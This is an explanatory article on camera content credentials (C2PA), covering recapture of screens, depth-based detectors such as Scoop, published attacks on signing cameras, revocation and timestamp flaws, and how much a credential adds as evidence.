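Apple certifies the sensors' keys, issues the time tokens, runs the servers, signs the result and decides what to revoke. According to InfoQ, developers discussing the launch online objected that even the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Google also has several roles for the Pixel, but C2PA is an open standard, and other companies can issue certificates and write validators.

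The common signature also concentrates the risk, because a leaked signing key could cast doubt on every reference image, much as the leaked master key undermined HDCP's protection of video cables. But Apple has an important advantage over the makers of copy protection, because it can keep this key in its own data centres instead of putting it in devices sold to customers.

Relying on one company also limits who can use the evidence. A photographer in Shanghai could not take a reference image at launch and had no other supplier. Apple requires a device running iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 to view one. It has given other developers tools to build viewers for those systems, but a rail controller using a Windows PC could not have opened the reference image of the bridge.

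## Photographing a screen, and the tests meant to detect it

Signing at the sensor protects the pixels but doesn't control what the lens points at. A photograph of a screen still gets a genuine signature, because the sensor did record the light coming from the screen.

Every statement in the manifest of a recaptured photograph may be true. The software records that a digital capture took place, which it did, and the time and camera model are correct. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes C2PA as a "declarative" system, whose signatures don't certify that the statements are true. With a recapture, even if they are true, a viewer can wrongly conclude that the camera photographed the scene itself rather than a screen.

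A test for recapture needs evidence about the scene itself. A photograph reduces a three-dimensional scene to one flat view, so a flat screen showing that view can replace the scene in front of the camera. Several recent detectors try to recover the lost depth.

### Recapture, misleading recapture and malicious recapture

Liu and colleagues, who built the Scoop detector, define a recapture as any photograph or video taken wholly or partly from a screen, projection or print. A snapshot of a living room with the television on is a recapture, and most people would see nothing wrong with it. A recapture is misleading if the viewer can't see that there is a display, usually because its edges are outside the picture. A misleading recapture is malicious if someone made the displayed content to deceive.

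Their example of a misleading but innocent recapture is a photograph of a large television showing an important event. If the screen fills the frame, viewers may think the photographer was at the event.

Scoop looks for misleading recaptures and leaves the viewer to judge whether they are malicious, because that depends on where the displayed picture came from and why someone made it. This is enough for a rail operator. If a picture of a flooded bridge was photographed from a screen, the operator should telephone someone near the bridge, whatever the photographer's motive.

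### Whether people can spot a recapture

Liu and colleagues first tested whether people can tell a photograph of a screen from an original without a detector. They showed 43 adults from their own university 16 photographs in random order on a 14-inch laptop. Eight were originals and eight were photographs of images displayed on large, high-quality televisions. The participants read definitions of both kinds and then labelled each picture. They were right 50.15% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

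Participants found little in the images to distinguish recaptured photographs from originals. They labelled 152 of the 344 views of recaptured photographs as recaptured, and 151 of the 344 views of originals. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, with one correction. The paper gives 56.1% as the rate at which people wrongly flagged originals, but that doesn't fit the overall score. It must be the share of originals that people recognised correctly, which makes the error rate 43.9%.

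The participants were 24 years old on average, and all the recaptures came from televisions that filled the frame. The margin of error runs from about 46% to 54%, so people may have a slight ability to spot recaptures that the study was too small to detect. A picture editor examining the full-size file might also do better. But the participants knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, and people scrolling through social media aren't told that.

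### Looking for traces of the screen

Older detectors search the picture for signs of a screen. A screen is a grid of dots and a camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, so photographing a screen can produce faint bands called moiré patterns. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues object that most of these detectors require advance knowledge of the screen and camera, both of which the attacker chooses.

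A recent detector of this type, in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), looks for moiré patterns, blurred edges and uneven lighting. Its purpose is closer to copy protection, since it is meant to stop people from photographing a screen and forwarding the result when an app blocks screenshots. It reached 98.89% accuracy on its own test images, nearly five percentage points better than a standard neural network. The paper acknowledges that the detector is weaker against very faithful recaptures from modern displays, and leaves deliberate attempts to fool it for future work. A detector for signed photographs would have to handle both from the start.

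### How Scoop compares two kinds of depth

Scoop measures depth with a time-of-flight sensor, which newer iPhones and some Android phones have. The sensor sends out light and times its return. If c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip, then:

distance = c × t ÷ 2

Light takes about 13 billionths of a second to reach an object two metres away and come back. Timing this round trip at each point in the picture gives a map of how far away everything is.

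Measured depth alone would cause far too many false alarms, because walls and floors are flat too. Scoop makes a second map with a neural network that estimates depth from only the colour photograph. When Liu and colleagues gave such networks a picture of a television with its frame visible, the networks estimated that the screen was flat. With the frame out of view, every network they tried estimated depth for the displayed scene as if it were real. Scoop uses this error, which people also make, to detect a photographed screen.

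| What the camera faces | Measured depth | Depth the picture implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A furnished room | Varied | Varied | No warning |
| A bare wall | Flat | Flat | No warning |
| A screen showing a furnished room, edges out of view | Flat | Varied | Warning |
| A screen showing a document | Flat | Flat | No warning, although it is a recapture |

Scoop divides the sensor's map into continuous surfaces and compares them with the network's map one at a time. Simple subtraction wouldn't work, because the sensor measures distance precisely but with little detail, and the network's map is detailed but often misjudges how far apart objects are. For each surface, Scoop first checks whether the network's map also has a single surface in that place. If not, it applies a looser test, which a region can pass if one surface covers, say, 90% of it. If that fails too, it tries to shift and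 turn one shape to fit the other. The viewer's software highlights in red any region that fails all three tests. Working by region lets Scoop catch a partial recapture, such as a cardboard cutout of a celebrity in a real room.

The phone stores the measured depth map in the photograph's provenance data, so the map has to survive legitimate editing. Liu and colleagues propose that editing software may remove depth data but never add any. If an editor crops the picture, the software crops the map to match. If someone pastes in an object, that area loses its depth data, and Scoop can detect it as a flat patch.

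### What the accuracy figures count

Liu and colleagues found no existing data set that combined depth measurements with enough recaptures, so they made one with 78 recapture scenarios and 44 ordinary scenes. The recaptures used three televisions, a projector and life-size cutouts. They recorded each scenario and scene as a photograph and a ten-second video, on an iPhone 14 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. They had developed Scoop on separate material.

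The paper's summary gives Scoop's "accuracy" as about 95% on the iPhone and 74% on the Samsung. The evaluation shows that these figures are true-positive rates, meaning the share of misleading recaptures that Scoop flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary scenes that it wrongly flagged.

| Phone | Recaptures flagged | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | About 2% |
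| iPhone 14 Pro with a coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The paper gives the iPhone's false-positive rate as 0.02%, which is impossible with 44 ordinary scenes because a single mistake would be 2.3%. Most likely, someone added a percent sign to the proportion 0.02. The other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes better than 78 and 44, so one item may have changed category. Using the totals of 77 and 45, the iPhone missed 4 recaptures and raised 1 false alarm, while the Samsung missed 20 and raised 8.

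One false alarm in 45 scenes is a good result, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. On the 16 photographs from the user study, both versions did much better than the participants. The iPhone version caught all eight recaptures and wrongly flagged one of the eight originals, while the Samsung version caught seven recaptures and also flagged one original.

The Samsung's sensor infers distance from a shift in the returning light wave, a method prone to errors from reflections. Its depth and colour cameras also lacked the factory alignment of the iPhone's. In the most complicated scenes, with several cutouts or a mixture of displays and real objects, the Samsung detected less than half the share of recaptures that the iPhone did. The depth map's level of detail also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues reduced the iPhone's map to roughly the Samsung's level of detail, its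 false-alarm rate rose to match the Samsung's. Most of the false alarms came from scenes full of flat surfaces, where the network's map contained small features that the measured map lacked.

Scoop also takes time and storage. Analysing an iPhone photograph took 69 seconds on average, on a computer with a server processor and a powerful graphics card. Using the coarser depth map cut this to three seconds but produced many more false alarms. The full depth map made a photograph's file about a quarter larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that a server could do the analysis once and attach the result to the file, which would spare viewers the wait but require them to trust the server.

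### What lies outside Scoop's reach

The phones' depth sensors worked up to about eight metres. Liu and colleagues consider this enough to detect most indoor recaptures, since a screen large enough to deceive from further away would be very expensive. This range is less useful for confirming genuine photographs. A bridge photographed from a riverbank is usually more than eight metres away, so Scoop, as tested, couldn't establish that it was there. Some sensors have a much longer range, including one made for professional cameras that reaches 450 metres.

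The comparison fails for flat subjects at any distance. A contract is as flat as a screen that displays one, so the two depth maps agree even if the screen shows an altered contract. Courts, insurers and banks handle many photographs of documents, and Scoop does not protect them from this kind of recapture.

Liu and colleagues also exclude displays shaped like the thing they show, such as a 3D-printed model, because the measured depth would match the depth the picture implies. They expect crude versions to fail, but they haven't tested this and so don't claim it. Scoop also relies on a camera whose provenance data can be trusted, which was not true of the Nikon Z6III.

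Verified times and places could expose some recaptures that depth checks miss, such as a picture of a Lancashire bridge with a location in London. Liu and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, because many pictures don't suggest a particular time or place. Satellite positioning also fails indoors, and people can falsify it.

### Attacks on the detectors

The recaptures in Scoop's data set were ordinary ones, not designed to fool a detector. Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) later tried to fool detectors in *Chimera*, and their signed fake photographs fooled both image-based recapture detectors and deepfake detectors at a high rate.

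Park and colleagues argue that recapture brings back the problem signatures were meant to avoid, which is that viewers must depend on software that looks for fakes. A signature is hard to forge, but this problem returns if an attacker can get one by photographing a display. The attack is still somewhat harder than before, because the picture must now pass two kinds of detector at once.

In August 2026, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) showed that depth sensors are vulnerable too, defeating recapture checks that rely on infrared depth sensors in both photographs and video. Phones' time-of-flight sensors generally use infrared light, so the result matters for Scoop's approach, although its comparison of two depth maps remains sound in principle. The comparison assumes that the colour camera and the depth sensor capture the same scene, which isn't guaranteed when they are separate sensors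 that work in different kinds of light.

### Measuring depth through the same lens

Ishizue and colleagues propose taking the colour picture and the depth measurement from the same sensor. Many phones already have a suitable type, the dual-pixel sensor. Each of its pixels has two halves, one receiving light from the left side of the lens and the other from the right. The sensor therefore records two slightly different views, like a pair of eyes.

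An object at the distance where the lens focuses appears in the same place in both views. Nearer and farther objects shift in opposite directions. If z is an object's distance, z₀ the focus distance and k a constant that depends on the lens, then approximately:

shift = k × (1/z − 1/z₀)

When a screen is photographed face-on, every point is about equally far away, so the shift between the two views is nearly the same everywhere. If the screen is at an angle, the shift changes evenly from one side to the other. In a real room, it jumps at the edge of a chair or a person. The defence builds a depth map from the two views and checks whether the map is consistent with the colour picture. Both are made from the same light through the same lens, so an attacker can't present a different scene to each.

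The idea was used earlier in face recognition, where *Single-Shot Face Anti-Spoofing for Dual Pixel Camera* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used dual-pixel depth to tell real faces from flat fakes. The two viewpoints were only about a millimetre apart, compared with roughly six centimetres for human eyes, so the shifts between the two images are tiny. *FoundDP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this small separation as the main limit on dual-pixel depth. The signal is weakest in areas with little texture or contrast, such as a white wall or a clear sky, because the software can't find matching points in the two images.

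The formula also shows that depth is harder to detect in distant scenes. For objects one and two metres away, 1/z differs by 0.5. For objects 50 and 100 metres away, it differs by only 0.01, so the difference in shift is fifty times smaller. A real bridge seen from across a valley can look almost as flat to such a sensor as a picture of it.

In Ishizue and colleagues' experiments, the defence detected every recaptured image and rejected no genuine ones. The strength of this result depends on how many images they tested. If a detector misses none of 50 recaptures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. The same team designed both the attack and the defence, so the result is good evidence that the defence stops this attack, but weaker evidence about attacks that other people might design against it.

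### Sony's 3D verification

Sony already sells a depth check with its signing cameras. On its page for news organisations, Sony acknowledges that a digital signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. Its cameras therefore record depth information at the moment of capture, and Sony's verification service uses it to check that the subject was three-dimensional. Sony says the sensor captures the image and depth along a single light axis. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links the depth data to the cameras' autofocus system.

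Because Sony's check uses a single axis, its picture and depth data come from the same viewpoint, which should give it the same basic advantage as the dual-pixel defence. Sony describes what its check can establish but not how it reaches a decision, so Ishizue and colleagues' results can't be assumed to apply to it.

As of December 2026, Sony lets individual photographers verify only still images. News organisations can also verify video, which Sony added in March 2026. The camera licence costs individuals $24.99 a year; the German report on the launch wrongly gave this as the monthly price. The verification report that individuals receive on a picture can show that the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject.

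Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that the system may be unable to make a determination in some conditions. This is sensible, because a system forced to choose would have to guess about pictures with little usable depth. But a check that gives an answer for only half of all photographs could have a very low error rate and still be of little use to a picture desk.

Sony tells news organisations that the verification has "a high degree of accuracy". To compare it with Scoop, a buyer would need the share of recaptures it misses, the share of genuine photographs it rejects and the share it leaves undecided, preferably from an outside laboratory that had tried to fool it. Sony also says that its report covers how a photograph was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. A staged accident with real people is a three-dimensional scene, so a test for flat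 screens would not detect the staging.

### What a detector's score adds to a valid signature

A signature check has a definite answer. The signature either matches the file or it doesn't, and better televisions will not change that. A recapture detector only makes one explanation of a picture more or less likely. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, where the odds are the chance that the picture is a recapture divided by the chance that it isn't:

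new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a recapture ÷ chance of this result from a real scene)

Suppose a rail controller receives a photograph with a valid signature, showing fallen masonry on a track from a few metres away, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a recapture. A recapture would also have a valid signature, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. If the photograph also includes a depth map, the controller can run Scoop. The table uses the error rates from Liu and colleagues' tests.

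| | iPhone 14 Pro | Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recapture before the depth check | 20% | 20% |
| After a warning | 91% | 51% |
| After no warning | 1% | 7% |

On the iPhone, either result would be very informative. On the Samsung, a warning would mean an even chance that the picture was genuine, which is enough reason for the controller to send someone to look but not enough to dismiss the picture.

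These numbers apply to recaptures like those in the data set. If the attacker can reliably beat the detector, a recapture produces no warning about as often as a real scene does. The fraction returns to roughly 1, and the controller is back at 20% without knowing it. The absence of a warning is therefore good evidence against a recapture by a casual hoaxer, but poor evidence against one by someone with the skills of Ishizue's team.

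The signature still makes the depth check more useful, because it protects the depth map from later changes. If researchers discover that a detector misses some kind of recapture, they can run a better detector on the same signed data years later. The result for an old photograph may then change, even though its signature is still valid.

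## What happens when a credential is checked, revoked or lost

The result a viewer sees depends on whether the signature matches the file, whether the certificate has expired or the maker has revoked it, and what the validator checks. The photograph of the flooded bridge can pass on the day of capture and fail a year later, or pass in one validator and fail in another. Many files also lose their credentials before they reach the viewer.

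### From the manifest to the result

Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) dated January, separates what a validator must do from what it may do.

| Step | Required | Optional or only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **Find the manifest** | Look inside the file and use the newest manifest there | Look elsewhere, such as at a web address given in the file |
| **Check the file** | Compare its hash with the one in the manifest | |
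| **Check the signature** | Reject the manifest if the signature doesn't match | |
| **Check the certificate** | Recognise the authorities on C2PA's trust list | Recognise other authorities too |
| **Check the timestamp** | Use a good timestamp and ignore a faulty one | |
| **Check for revocation** | Read any status reports stored in the file | Ask the certificate's issuer online |
| **Display the result** | Add warnings to any data shown from an invalid manifest | Hide such data altogether |

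The timestamp has to come before the final verdict on the certificate, because it determines which date the validator uses. If a certificate is valid from date a to date b, it passes when:

a ≤ t ≤ b

Here t is the time in a trusted timestamp or, if the file has none, the time of the check. Suppose a camera's certificate expires on 31 December and its owner photographs the bridge in November. In February, a validator accepts the picture if it has a trusted timestamp and rejects it otherwise, even though nobody has changed the file.

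The rules on revocation are looser. A camera can check its certificate's status with the issuer just before signing and store the response in the file, where validators must read it. If there is no stored response, C2PA lets the validator query the issuer but doesn't require it, because the query can reveal which picture someone is checking. This risk is greatest with a phone like the Pixel 10, which uses a separate certificate for each photograph.

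A validator that skips the online revocation check records an informational code rather than a failure code. The manifest can still be "valid" and even "trusted", so the display warnings for invalid manifests don't apply. If an issuer provides no way to check whether a certificate has been revoked, the validator must treat the certificate as not revoked.

### The security analysis of April 2026

Golaszewski and colleagues work at the US National Security Agency, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They studied version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's conformance programme.

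The formal part of the work used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. This software starts from what one party has seen, such as a validator holding a signed photograph, and works out the essentially different ways the other parties could have acted to produce it. It assumes an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. If the camera and the validator have different values for the same item in any of these cases, the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree on it.

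The models showed that cameras and validators agree on the assertions in a manifest but may not agree on its trusted timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so the same signature can exist with several different dates. An honest timestamp service issues timestamps only for the current time, so a replacement from such a service is too late rather than too early. It can still mislead anyone who reads it as the time of capture.

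Golaszewski and colleagues found two security goals in C2PA's specification and added three that they think any such system needs.

| Goal | Set by | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim integrity:** validators detect changes to the credential | C2PA | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
| **Weak file integrity:** validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
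| **Timestamp agreement:** camera and validator have the same timestamp | The researchers | Timestamps can be replaced |
| **Validator consistency:** validators using the same version and trust lists agree | The researchers | Validators contradict each other |
| **Strong file integrity:** validators detect any change to the file | The researchers | Some bytes are unprotected |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails all five goals. On the first two, this April verdict is harsher than their February announcement of a talk on the same work, in which they wrote that C2PA does make changes to its assertions evident. The April verdict depends on compromised keys, because an issuer can't effectively stop their misuse if validators don't check for revocation. As long as the key and the device are sound, the formal models support C2PA's claim that nobody can secretly rewrite the assertions.

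The unprotected bytes exist partly for privacy. A photographer may want to remove a location after taking a picture, and can do so without breaking the signature if the location is left out of the hash. This also lets someone else insert a false location, as the researchers did in their test with the Pixel 10 Pro. They propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle removals. Later, in October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that unprotected bytes could still give a validly signed image a misleadingly early time.

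An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later because its certificate had expired, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Signers don't have to include a trusted timestamp, but since version 2.2 an archive has been able to add one to a signed file later, which would help if it did so before the certificate expired.

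Validators also contradicted each other about whether an image was valid and whether AI had made it. The specification leaves room for this because a validator has to support only one version, and it may skip parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise and process the rest. The conformance programme doesn't make up for this since, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and examines neither the products' functions nor their source code. Software faults can also produce wrong verdicts. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) describes an update that fixed several such faults in a validator for Drupal, a system for running websites.

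### Nikon's forgeries after the revocation

After Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign pictures it had not taken, Nikon could act only on its own systems. According to Heise's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off its online verification service for all its cameras, but other websites still accepted the forgeries. The column called for C2PA members to test each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if the testing delayed a product.

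Nikon announced the revocation in September 2025, but Golaszewski and colleagues say Horshack's certificate was revoked in November. If they are right, the revocation came two to three months after Nikon confirmed the fault, which is not much faster than the ninety days' notice in the Blu-ray agreement.

The researchers later ran one of Horshack's signed AI images through two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues say this test took place more than six months after the revocation, but Nikon revoked the certificate in November and their paper is dated 23 April 2026, slightly less than six months later.

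Verifieddit gave the better answer, but the answer is hard to use because it came without a reason. A file can be invalid because someone tampered with it, a website compressed it or a certificate expired. A picture editor who knew that Nikon had revoked the certificate would ask the photographer for other evidence. An editor who saw only "invalid" might suspect an honest photographer of altering the picture. An editor who used Adobe's tool would have had no reason to ask the photographer anything.

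### C2PA's reasons and repairs

C2PA's documents defend some of the choices that the researchers criticise. On revocation, the two sides disagree about how to protect the viewer's privacy. Under C2PA's method, a validator asks the issuer about one certificate at a time. Alternatively, the issuer can publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, which the validator downloads and searches itself. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer lists because the issuer then never learns which picture someone is checking. C2PA rules out lists because a validator would have to download a complete one, which could be long, for every issuer it encountered.

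Single-use certificates strengthen both arguments, because each status check then reveals more about the viewer, and revoking everything that one phone had signed could add thousands of entries to a revocation list. Requiring cameras to store a status report when they sign would avoid both problems, but the report can't reveal a fault discovered later. For example, the certificate behind Horshack's flying pug was in good standing on the day the camera used it.

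Version 2.3 addresses one of the researchers' complaints by letting a camera declare which version of the specification it followed, though the declaration is optional. It also lets software record which trust list it used when it checked an earlier manifest, and it clarifies the rules for handling revocation reports. The online revocation check is still optional. C2PA moved away from what the researchers wanted on unprotected bytes by allowing exclusions in one more hashing method. Its announcement of the release focuses mostly on other additions, such as live video and new file types.

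Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism, financial disclosure or legal evidence. That advice makes sense when a validator's result is the only evidence. An editor who also knows the photographer, has the original file and checks the certificate's status separately is much less exposed to the faults they found.

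### Honest pictures with a revoked certificate

Trusted timestamps are meant to limit the damage revocation does to genuine pictures. In its security guidance, C2PA explains that they let an issuer revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, based on when they were made. If a thief steals a camera's key on 1 June, the issuer can revoke the certificate from that date, and the signatures on the owner's timestamped pictures from May remain valid.

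Revoking credentials from a chosen date can't separate forgeries from genuine pictures if the fault was present from the start, as in Nikon's case. Suppose a camera model signs a million photographs over two years before anyone finds such a fault, and 50 of them are forgeries. If the maker dates the revocation from the discovery, all 50 forgeries keep valid credentials. If it dates the revocation from the launch, the forgeries lose their credentials, but so do 999,950 genuine pictures. Their owners can't take the pictures again, and some may already be evidence in an insurance claim or a court case.

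Version 2.3 is also unclear about whether older pictures remain valid when they should. According to C2PA's security guidance, people can validate manifests indefinitely, even if the issuer later revokes the certificate. But under the specification's rule for online checks, a timestamped picture passes only if its timestamp falls within the period covered by the issuer's response, which is usually short and recent. Read literally, the rule would make a validator that checks online today reject a picture from last year that it would have accepted without the check. The rule for stored reports does allow for earlier timestamps, so this looks like a drafting error. Validators would give different results depending on whether they follow the wording or the intention.

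The Pixel gives each photograph its own certificate, so Google could withdraw trust from one picture without affecting the rest, much as Apple can with a reference image. This avoids only part of the problem, because someone first has to find out which pictures are false. If a fault affects every phone of a model and leaves no trace in the files, the maker faces the same choice as Nikon.

### Lost credentials and how to recover them

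Most people who view a photograph see a copy that a website or messaging app has made smaller. Re-encoding a picture changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the copy looks identical. If the platform discards the manifest, the viewer has nothing to check. If it keeps the old manifest, the validator reports a mismatch, just as it would after deliberate tampering.

A platform can avoid this by checking the original and signing a new manifest for its copy, as a picture desk does after a crop. Viewers then rely on the platform to have checked properly. C2PA can't force anyone to re-sign copies, and according to its security guidance, the standard offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely.

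Losing a credential can leave a photographer worse off than before credentials existed. According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, software or people can count the absence of C2PA data against a file when they judge its trustworthiness. A genuine photo of a flood that lost its credential in a messaging app would look no better supported than a generated image.

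C2PA's remedy is the soft binding, which links a picture to its manifest without depending on exact bytes. One kind is a watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels that can carry an identifier. The other is a fingerprint, a short summary of how the picture looks, which stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes it. Software uses either one to look up the manifest in an online repository, and version 2.2 of the specification came with a standard way to make the request. The lookup works only if someone has stored the manifest there and, for a watermark, marked the picture before it spread.

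A soft binding is weaker evidence than a hash. C2PA acknowledges that such a binding may link a manifest to several files, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that attackers can craft a picture to match somebody else's. A small edit may also go unnoticed. If someone raised the water in a genuine photograph until it covered the bridge, the fingerprint might still lead to the genuine credential. A rail controller should treat a recovered manifest as the history of a similar picture and compare the two pictures before drawing any conclusion.

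### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Some AI companies watermark the images their systems generate. A file can then contain both a credential and a watermark as evidence of its origin, but current validators and watermark detectors work separately. "Authenticated Contradictions" sorts the possible results into four groups.

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
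| **Valid manifest** | The two agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't | The manifest is the only evidence |
| **No valid manifest** | Evidence of AI, but no history | No evidence either way |

The researchers produced the conflicting case with 500 AI-generated images. Each image had a valid manifest that described human editing and did not mention AI, and a watermark that identified the image as AI-generated. The manifest and the watermark each passed their own check. Nobody had to forge a signature to leave AI out of the manifests.

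The proposed remedy is to read both the credential and the watermark and flag any conflict. The watermark was a string of 256 bits. An unmarked picture should match about half of those bits by chance, and the detector required three quarters to match, so accidental detections should be extremely rare. The joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 conflicting images that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

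The perfect score comes from a narrow test. All 3,500 images were versions of the same 500, which came from one generator, and the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew what to look for. None was a camera photograph, so the test doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a real one. The researchers also signed the manifests with their own certificate, which is not on C2PA's trust list, so a validator that relied on that list could report them as valid but not trusted. The experiment does establish that two sound checks can give opposite results for one file, and that software that reads both can detect the conflict.

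A conflict between a camera credential and a watermark would be a strong reason to look more closely. If a manifest describes the bridge picture as a digital capture but a detector finds an AI watermark in it, the camera may have photographed a generated image on a screen. A simulated screenshot doesn't show whether a watermark would survive this, because it involves no lens. The lack of a watermark is much weaker evidence. The paper cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, and researchers have repeatedly shown that determined attackers can remove the marks.

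## What the earlier record predicts for cameras, and where the comparison fails

Writers compared signing cameras with copy protection and liveness checks before the cameras had much of a record of their own. In November 2023, soon after Leica announced the M11-P, an anonymous essay, Low Entropy's *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM*, linked such cameras to digital rights management (DRM), or copy protection. The title's charge concerns motive rather than whether the signing would work. Liu and colleagues compared recapture with the fakes used against face recognition, but noted that many of the defences engineers have since developed deal only with faces, so they offer no general way to recognise a photograph of a screen.

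The table lists five predictions inferred from the histories of copy protection and liveness checks. None of the researchers named here has proposed them as a set. They were written in December 2026, when it was already known how cameras had failed over the past two years, so a good fit with those failures is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
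|---|---|
| Attackers will get round the cryptography | Someone forges a signature without access to the key |
| Owners will test attacks on their own devices in private | Makers notice most attacks while people are still developing them |
| One published break will serve many people | Only experts manage to repeat published breaks |
| Repairs will reach devices in use more slowly than new breaks | Makers fix most devices before a break becomes usable |
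| Detectors will do worse against attacks made after them | Error rates stay the same when new attacks appear |

### How the predictions fare

People could copy films by recording the player's output, however strong the encryption, and fraudsters attack face checks with false video that bypasses the sensor. Attacks on cameras fit this pattern well. Horshack made the Nikon Z6III sign a picture it hadn't taken, without having its key. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) got the same result with Google's Pixel camera app, which Buchanan chose because it had C2PA's highest security grade. The signing keys never left their protected chip, but whoever controlled the phone's operating system could have the chip sign anything. Copy protection fits least well because its cryptography was itself weak. DVD keys were short, and cryptographers had found a weakness in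 HDCP nine years before its master key leaked.

In 2000, the SDMI researchers already expected pirates to buy a player and experiment privately on the detector inside it. Bkav worked on its Face ID mask before showing anyone a video. Horshack and Buchanan used devices they had in hand and checked their forgeries with public validators. Apple's system fits this pattern less well. An attacker can study an iPhone at home, but Apple's servers score every negative before signing the result, so Apple may have a record of failed attempts. Private testing also helps the defence, since the public knows about the Nikon and Pixel faults only because the people who found them chose to publish.

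The DVD decryption code is the classic case of one break serving many people. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a recent case from liveness checks, a ready-made toolkit that passes off fake photos and videos as a live camera feed. (KYC, "know your customer", is the banks' term for identity checks.) By the time Buchanan published in August 2026, freely available software could take over fully updated Pixels, and forging a credential no longer required skill with hardware. The Nikon fault probably served far fewer people, because Nikon suspended its service so soon. A deeper difference is that a forged camera credential vouches for only one picture, so although the forging method spreads, each forger still has to apply it.

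Blu-ray's attackers had a fresh key ready before the discs that blocked the old one went on sale. Europe's first specification for testing defences against injection appeared in 2024, three years after Chinese prosecutors described the tax-invoice fraud. Nikon's signing service for cameras has been suspended for fifteen months. Buchanan reports that new ways to take over Android phones appear faster than Google can ship patches, partly because of language models. Buchanan also reports that makers mostly can't patch flaws in hardware they have already sold. C2PA's specification had already described the gap that allowed the misleading timestamp Buchanan demonstrated in October.

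Some repairs were quicker. A security update blocked Buchanan's original attack on a cheap Samsung phone, though Buchanan thinks the timing was a coincidence. Google also appears to have removed the "captured with a camera" label from a forged demonstration video on the day the article came out. Buchanan replaced the video with another forgery. A platform can quickly correct the label on one file, but this doesn't stop phones from producing more forgeries.

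The record on detectors is harder to interpret. Cinavia worked for years before software could remove its mark without audible loss, while edited pictures defeated Android's blink test soon after its release. For photographs, Ishizue and colleagues defeated infrared depth checks in August 2026, a year after Liu and colleagues presented Scoop. The next attack on Ishizue and colleagues' own dual-pixel defence will properly test the prediction, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

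### What counts as a failure

C2PA, Buchanan, and Liu and colleagues would each count camera failures differently. C2PA bases trust on the identity of the product that signed the file. Buchanan argues that this model breaks down once a phone can sign files that didn't come from its sensor. By that standard, the Pixel and the Z6III failed, but a camera that signs a photo of a television has not. Liu and colleagues count the photo of the television as a failure too, because it deceives the viewer.

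Goedecke, a software engineer, asks whether a clever attacker could forge a C2PA signature and answers "Kind of". The hedge is accurate because, in the cases Goedecke has in mind, the signature is real but the attacker has tricked the camera into treating other data as a photograph.

A rail controller needs the broader definition, but an engineer fixing the camera needs the narrower ones because they show where the fault is. A camera maker can truthfully report that its signing has never failed while picture editors are receiving signed photographs of screens, and each will think the other is being evasive.

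Liveness checks avoid part of this argument because a standard defines their error rates. A bank can say that a product missed 2% of a certain kind of fake and decide whether that is acceptable. C2PA's assurance levels don't provide an estimate of how many of a product's signed pictures are false. Without that estimate, people tend to judge the product as they would copy protection, which they consider a failure after one successful attack.

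### Why some forgeries may be tolerable

That standard is too strict for cameras, because one forged photograph does not make other people's signed photographs false. If one signed picture in a million were a forgery, a credential would still be excellent evidence in most situations. But if one in a million buyers of a popular film broke its copy protection, that would be enough to put the film online, where a single copy can supply everyone.

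Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 dramatic photographs, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. Half the genuine ones have a camera credential, and so do two of the fakes.

| | Genuine | Fake | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a credential** | 450 | 2 | 0.4% |
| **Without a credential** | 450 | 98 | 18% |
| **All photographs** | 900 | 100 | 10% |

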